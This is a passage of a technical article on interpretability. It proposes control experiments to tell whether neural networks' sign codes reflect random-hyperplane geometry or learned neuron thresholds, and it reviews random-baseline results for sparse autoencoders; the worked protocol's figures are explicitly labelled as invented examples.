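A neuron with a randomly placed threshold could still be important, because training can give large output weights to a few hyperplanes that happen to be useful, without moving them. In the earlier example with two classes in 100 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random hyperplanes did far better than a typical one. To rule out this kind of selection, one would have to search equally thoroughly for useful neurons among random hyperplanes applied to the same inputs.

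Arora and colleagues also found that they needed roughly 100 times as many units when they used the layers' outputs, in which the next weight matrix has already mixed the neurons. They suggest that neurons make better units because the activation function acts on each one separately, which makes their axes special. But an untrained network has the same activation function, so this explanation alone would make its neurons' axes special too.

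Work on how few neurons a model needs gives another reason not to equate a neuron's job with its sign. As inneratom-ai recounts, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most strongly activated of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a Qwen model and set the rest to zero, apart from one block of neurons that they left untouched. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. For any given token, the signs of most neurons therefore hardly matter. A sign code also ignores the difference between strong and weak activations, which matters a great deal. A neuron may have a single clear job when it is strongly active even if the point where its activation crosses zero has no meaning.

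inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Larger models are sparser in relative terms, but there is more to explain for each token.

### If neurons are meaningful, can the code still be a hash?

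If most neurons serve distinct functions, their hyperplanes are not random draws from a single Gaussian, whatever its covariance. The covariance model that worked well for small image classifiers would fail for these language models, much as it did for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

But the sign code as a whole could still follow the angle law, because the law describes the average behaviour of many hyperplanes and doesn't require each one to be random. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has 100 boundaries through the origin, spaced exactly 1.8° apart, and each marks a distinction that someone could name. Two inputs 45° apart then differ in 25 bits, exactly as the angle law predicts. With 100 random boundaries, the number would typically be off by about four, so the layer with meaningful boundaries is the more accurate hash.

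This layer satisfies the weak form, even though every neuron in it is interpretable. The semantic reading also requires the boundaries to lie between the classes more often than random hyperplanes would.

Even when training gives some signs a role, the Hamming fraction may barely change. In the running example, cosine similarity is 0.5 within a class and 0.1 between classes. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and all of them are random hyperplanes, inputs from different classes differ in about 135 more bits than inputs from the same class. If 20 of the neurons are replaced with perfect detectors, always on for one class and always off for the other, any one of them identifies the class without error, but the gap only grows to about 152 bits. An extra 3° between the classes would have the same effect. The increase of about 17 bits is also smaller than the random variation in the gap when comparing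 a single same-class pair with a single different-class pair, which is about 22 bits.

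## Experiments that can tell geometry from learned thresholds

An experiment that separates the two readings has to keep training's effect on the angles and remove only its effect on individual thresholds. Most published comparisons remove both effects or neither. Each control below starts from sign-kNN on the signs of one chosen layer in a trained image classifier.

### Simple baselines

The easiest control to run is nearest-neighbour classification on raw pixels by cosine similarity, with the same training images, test images and number of neighbours as sign-kNN. Under the strong form, it should be about as accurate as the trained network's sign codes. If the sign codes are clearly more accurate, the strong form is wrong for that dataset, but we still don't know whether the gain came from better angles or better thresholds.

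The same classifier can also use the angles between the layer's preactivation vectors, after we divide each neuron's values by their standard deviation so that a few large neurons don't dominate. Under the weak form, the signs should do no better than these angles, but under the semantic reading they could. The signs could also do worse even with well-placed thresholds, because in a layer of 1,024 neurons the cosine similarity uses 1,024 real numbers and the sign code only 1,024 bits. A tie is weak evidence if both methods are already close to the network's own accuracy.

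A third baseline is the same architecture, untrained, with several random initializations. Under the strong form, this baseline should separate the classes about as well as the trained network. Random layers compress the angles between inputs, so nearest neighbours by cosine similarity are a fairer measure here than a short sign code. If the trained network does better, the result fits the weak form and the semantic reading equally well.

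*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends randomized networks as a standard comparison for interpretability research. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses in a dead salmon that was shown photographs of people. In the paper's demonstration, a simple probe on an untrained language model predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the easy false positives. The harder ones are effects that are well above chance but not much larger than in a randomized network.

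### Three codes of the same length

A more specific test compares three codes with the same number of bits, all computed from the vectors that enter the layer.

- **Isotropic code:** random hyperplanes with no favoured direction, passing through the average of those vectors.
- **Matched code:** random hyperplanes whose weights have the same mean and covariance as the trained weights. Each one also copies the firing rate of a trained neuron, which is the share of training images that switch it on.
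- **Neurons' own code:** the layer's actual sign code.

The matched code is easy to generate. Let w₁, …, wₘ be the trained weight vectors, each divided by the standard deviation of its neuron's preactivation, and let w̄ be their mean. A new weight vector is

w′ = w̄ + [g₁(w₁ − w̄) + … + gₘ(wₘ − w̄)] / √m

where g₁, …, gₘ are independent standard normal draws. To copy a firing rate of 20%, we choose the bias that switches the new hyperplane on for 20% of the training images.

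We define the metric gap as the accuracy of the matched code minus that of the isotropic code. It measures how much accuracy the layer gains from stretching its inputs and, to a lesser extent, from its firing rates. The placement gap is the accuracy of the neurons' own code minus that of the matched code, and it measures the gain from the positions of individual hyperplanes. The weak form allows a large metric gap but predicts a placement gap of about zero, while the semantic reading predicts a positive one. The closest precedent is an experiment in which Guth and colleagues redrew a network's weights from the learned covariances, but they measured the accuracy of the whole network.

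A placement gap of zero doesn't always support the weak form. In the earlier example of two concentric circles, a layer with well-chosen biases gave every point on the inner circle the same code. If the two classes are equally common, each neuron in that layer is on for about 13% of inputs. A random hyperplane with the same firing rate lies at the same distance from the centre, so the matched code works as well as the neurons, although a hash that depends only on angles could not. To detect such cases, we can rerun the matched code with every hyperplane passing through the average input. If accuracy falls, the threshold offsets contain class information.

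The covariance can also capture some specialization. If a tenth of the neurons detect fur, the weights will vary a lot along the fur direction, and many matched hyperplanes will have normals close to it. The placement gap then understates how specialized the neurons are.

A few meaningful neurons can also be hard to detect in a long code, as in the earlier calculation with 20 perfect detectors among 1,000 neurons. To find them, we can pick the neuron whose bit best predicts each class on the training images and test it on new images. We can then repeat the search among an equal number of matched hyperplanes, a step missing from Balogh's comparison.

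Sign-kNN gives every bit the same weight, so the result may depend on the classifier. *Simple Classification using Binary Data* (2017) describes an alternative designed for the signs of random hyperplanes. It selects small random groups of bits and records how strongly each class dominates each pattern of those bits. To classify a new input, it adds up the recorded values for the patterns in that input's code. Running this classifier on all three codes would show whether the neuron code contains informative combinations of bits that sign-kNN misses.

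### Pairs at the same angle

We can also test a prediction of the weak form without a classifier. Given the angle between two preactivation vectors, the Hamming fraction should add no information about whether the inputs share a class.

To test this, we sort pairs of images by angle into 1° bins and compare the average Hamming fraction of same-class and different-class pairs within each bin. By the angle law, the expected fraction changes by 0.6 percentage points across a 1° bin. Across a 10° bin it would change by 5.6 points, and the same-class pairs would probably cluster at the smaller angles, so their lower average fraction could look like evidence of learned thresholds.

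The semantic reading predicts that different-class pairs will differ in more bits than same-class pairs at the same angle. This is what Black and colleagues predicted about boundaries between classes, with the angle now held fixed. A regression can test it without bins:

log-odds that a pair shares a class = f(θ) + βH

where f is a flexible curve fitted to the data, θ the angle and H the Hamming fraction. The weak form predicts β = 0, and the semantic reading predicts that β is negative.

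The angle must come from the preactivations, because if we used the layer's inputs, a learned stretch would make β negative even in a perfect hash. Extreme preactivations can also distort the cosine and unfairly favor the Hamming fraction. We can check for this by repeating the test with extreme values clipped. Another check is to run the procedure on matched hyperplanes that pass through the average input, using their own preactivation angles. β should be close to zero for these hyperplanes.

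We should estimate the uncertainty of this test by resampling images rather than pairs. A set of 2,000 images contains 1,999,000 pairs, but each image appears in 1,999 of them, so treating the pairs as independent would overstate the test's precision.

We should then subtract each neuron's average preactivation, recompute the angles and signs, and repeat the test. This spreads out the angles and moves every threshold to the average of its neuron's values. If the difference between same-class and different-class pairs disappears, it depended on the thresholds set by the biases. If it remains, the directions of the hyperplanes must contribute. We can't tell from either result whether the network uses the extra information.

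### Rotations, shuffled labels and equal-angle edits

Another control applies the random rotation described earlier to the standardized preactivation vectors before taking their signs. Sign-kNN's accuracy should stay about the same if the weak form is right and fall if the neurons' thresholds matter.

The rotation is a quick substitute for the matched code because each rotated coordinate is also a random mixture of the trained neurons, but it doesn't match their firing rates. If many neurons are on for nearly all inputs, the rotation could even raise accuracy, and such a rise would count against the semantic reading for the code as a whole. Guth and colleagues' results suggest that the rotation would change accuracy little in their networks, where the activation function can act in random directions as long as the next layer is aligned with them.

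We can test whether the correct labels matter by training the same architecture on randomly shuffled labels until it fits them, then checking how well its sign codes cluster by true class. The strong form predicts that they will cluster about as well as after ordinary training. We would expect worse clusters under both the weak form and the semantic reading, so this control can't distinguish between those two. He et al. tried a milder version, with at most 30% of the labels randomized.

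If training puts thresholds between whatever groups a network has to tell apart, the same networks should show a positive placement gap for the shuffled labels on the training images. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because networks may memorize arbitrary labels differently from how they learn real classes.

Finally, we can ask whether changing signs does more damage than other changes that turn the activation vector equally far. If the activations are roughly Gaussian and symmetric around zero, these three edits all turn it by 37°:

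| Edit | Signs changed |
|---|---|
| Replace the magnitudes of 55% of the neurons with random ones, keeping their signs | 0% |
| Flip the signs of 10% of the neurons | 10% |
| Turn the whole vector in a random direction | about 20% |

For each of the three edits, we would change one layer and let the later layers respond normally. With other activations, we would adjust the strength of each edit until the angles match. If only the angle matters, the three edits should be about equally harmful. If the network depends on the signs themselves, each edit in the table should do more harm than the one above it. But a network could depend heavily on its signs even if no threshold lay at a class boundary, so the result would be evidence about what the network uses, but not direct evidence about where the class information comes from.

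| Control | Strong form | Weak form | Semantic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine neighbours on raw inputs | About as accurate as sign-kNN | May be worse | May be worse |
| Cosine neighbours on preactivations | At least as accurate as sign-kNN | At least as accurate as sign-kNN | May be worse |
| Untrained network | Separates classes as well as a trained one | May be worse | Worse |
| Metric gap | About zero | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
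| Placement gap | About zero | About zero | Positive |
| Pairs at the same angle | Same Hamming fraction | Same Hamming fraction | Higher for different classes |
| Random rotation before taking signs | Little change | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Training on shuffled labels | True classes still cluster | Weaker clusters | Weaker clusters |

### A worked protocol

Suppose we want to test the last hidden layer of a fully connected network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, trained on CIFAR-10. The results in this example are invented.

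Before looking at any results, we fix the code length at 64 bits, the number of neighbours at 15, and the smallest placement gap that matters at one percentage point. Short codes keep accuracy well below its ceiling, so differences can show up. We use 20,000 training images as the reference set and 5,000 test images as queries, the same sizes Göring and colleagues used to check whether the number of neighbours affects the results.

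We train ten networks from different random starts. For each one, we draw 50 isotropic codes, 50 matched codes and 50 random sets of 64 neurons, and average the accuracy within each group. We also hash the raw pixels with 50 isotropic codes. Each network thus gives us one placement gap, and if s is the standard deviation of the ten gaps, the 95% confidence interval for their mean is

mean ± 2.26 × s/√10

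With s = 0.7 points, this is ±0.5. Treating the 500 draws as independent would make the interval far too narrow, because draws from one network share a training run.

For the equal-angle test, we use 2,000 test images and the full 1,024-bit codes. We average the difference between different-class and same-class pairs over the 1° bins, and resample both networks and images to get the interval.

| Invented result | Raw angles suffice | Learned angles suffice | Neurons add information |
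|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic code of raw pixels | 47.8% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Isotropic code of the layer's input | 48.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Matched code | 48.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Neurons' own code | 48.2% | 50.2% | 55.0% |
| Placement gap in points, 95% interval | −0.4 to 0.6 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 4.1 to 5.9 |
| Extra differing bits for different-class pairs at the same angle | 1 ± 3 | 2 ± 3 | 32 ± 6 |

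If raw angles suffice, we would accept the strong form for this dataset and code length. In that case, training has added almost nothing, and the interval excludes a placement gap of a full point.

If learned angles suffice, the strong form is wrong and we would accept the weak form. In that case, the earlier layers have improved the angles enough to add 14 points, and the metric gap adds another 5. But random hyperplanes with the same statistics do as well as the real neurons, and the Hamming fraction gives no further information about class once the angle is known.

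If the neurons add information, the weak form also fails. Two different tests would then show that the neurons separate the classes better than the angles can explain, as expected under the semantic reading. We still wouldn't know which neurons are responsible or what any of them means.

Real results may be less clear. If ten networks gave a mean placement gap of 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 2.9, the interval would run from −0.6 to 3.6, which includes both zero and gaps large enough to matter. Ten networks would then be too few, and narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 35.

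If we have only one network because retraining is too expensive, we can compare its full sign code with 999 matched codes. If b of them are at least as accurate, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. A small p-value means the network's thresholds are unusually good for its covariance and firing rates, but it doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same result.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

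Research on sparse autoencoders shows how much a random baseline can change how we interpret a good score. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary vector for each latent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some encoder or decoder parameters fixed at random values. Most of their results concern a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents.

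In the main comparison, the best random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The table gives three other scores for one common type of autoencoder. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. Probing accuracy uses the single best latent for each concept, and chance is 0.5. The editing score is high if changing latents alters one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

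| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder, isotropic | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Random decoder, matched covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder, isotropic | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Random encoder, matched covariance | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The result weakens the claim that good scores prove an autoencoder has found the model's real features. But no single baseline matched the trained version on everything, and the most successful one is less random than it sounds. Its decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A vector can satisfy this and still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its start. Two random vectors in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine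 of about 0.02, so the decoder could still learn a lot under this constraint.

The random encoder is closest to a random-hyperplane hash, because training can adjust when each latent switches on but not the direction it responds to. It was clearly worse than the trained version, although about 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

Matching the covariance of the activations made the random decoder better at reconstructing them but the random encoder much worse. A test of sign codes should therefore report results for both isotropic and covariance-matched hyperplanes, because matching does not always give the stronger baseline.

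Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. We could run a similar test for sign codes by taking a layer of matched hyperplanes, replacing some with hyperplanes placed between classes, and checking that the protocol finds a placement gap. Without this check, a gap of zero might only mean that the protocol can't detect one.

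### A measure that random networks do not match

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a measure that does differ between trained and random networks. They trained one autoencoder on the input to a layer of a language model and another on the layer's output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes slightly. With 32 active latents on each side, it has 1,024 relevant entries per token. If only a few are large, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, which makes the computation easier to follow.

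They compared a trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model with a copy whose weights were randomly reset, averaging over 10 million tokens. The trained model's Jacobian had substantially fewer large entries, both with ordinary autoencoders and, by a wider margin, with autoencoders trained to make the Jacobian sparse. This difference from the random baseline supports the interpretability claim, whereas the explanation scores that Heap and colleagues measured were similar for trained and random models.

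The number of entries above a threshold falls when the entries become sparser, but also when they all shrink. Farnik and colleagues checked for this in their sparsity training and found that the entries shrank only slightly, so most of the effect was real sparsity. Resetting the weights can also change the scale of the entries, so the comparison with random networks needs the same check. Like any comparison with an untrained network, this one also can't be used to distinguish the weak form from the semantic reading.

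### Controls in studies of sign codes

No published study appears to have run the three-code comparison or the equal-angle test on sign codes. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) report the most extensive controls in *The Signs Were Always There*. They took the signs of the running total passed between a language model's blocks. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they chose 50 example tokens and looked for coordinates whose sign distinguishes those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary.

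A coordinate's score for a concept is (1 + |p − q|)/2, where p is the share of the concept's tokens with a positive sign and q is the share in the rest of the vocabulary. The best coordinate's score, averaged over concepts, was 0.85–0.88 across four models. For random sets of 50 tokens, the 95th percentile of the best coordinate's score was 0.63–0.65, roughly what coin tosses would give for the best of a few thousand coordinates. This difference rules out luck, but random hyperplanes would also beat coin tosses if a concept's tokens lie close together in angle.

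A coordinate that is positive for half the vocabulary can't score above 0.75, so the highest-scoring coordinates must split the vocabulary unevenly. Random hyperplanes through the origin can also do this if the token vectors have a large mean, so it is worth running the rotation control both with and without the mean.

Setting every magnitude to 1 preserved 56–94% of the models' top-five accuracy at predicting the next token. Shuffling the signs between coordinates reduced it to zero. But we would expect a large difference from the angles alone, because keeping the signs preserves most of a vector's direction, while shuffling them usually turns it by close to 90°.

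The intervention results are harder to explain away. When Nalagatla and colleagues flipped the signs of a concept's coordinates, the models' scores for the concept's tokens fell by an average of 5 to 22, depending on the model. Flipping random coordinates, or those of an unrelated set, had no such effect. But the coordinates that define a concept probably have larger magnitudes than average, because those whose signs change with context tend to be small and fall below the selection threshold. Flipping them may therefore rotate the vector further than the control flips do. A control that rotates the vector by the same angle would test whether this explains the difference.

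To test whether the original coordinates are special, we could rotate all the vectors at random, select the best coordinates for the concept in the rotated space, flip their signs, and rotate back. If this suppressed the concept as well as flipping signs in the original coordinates, the effect would depend on the concept's direction and not on the coordinates the model uses.
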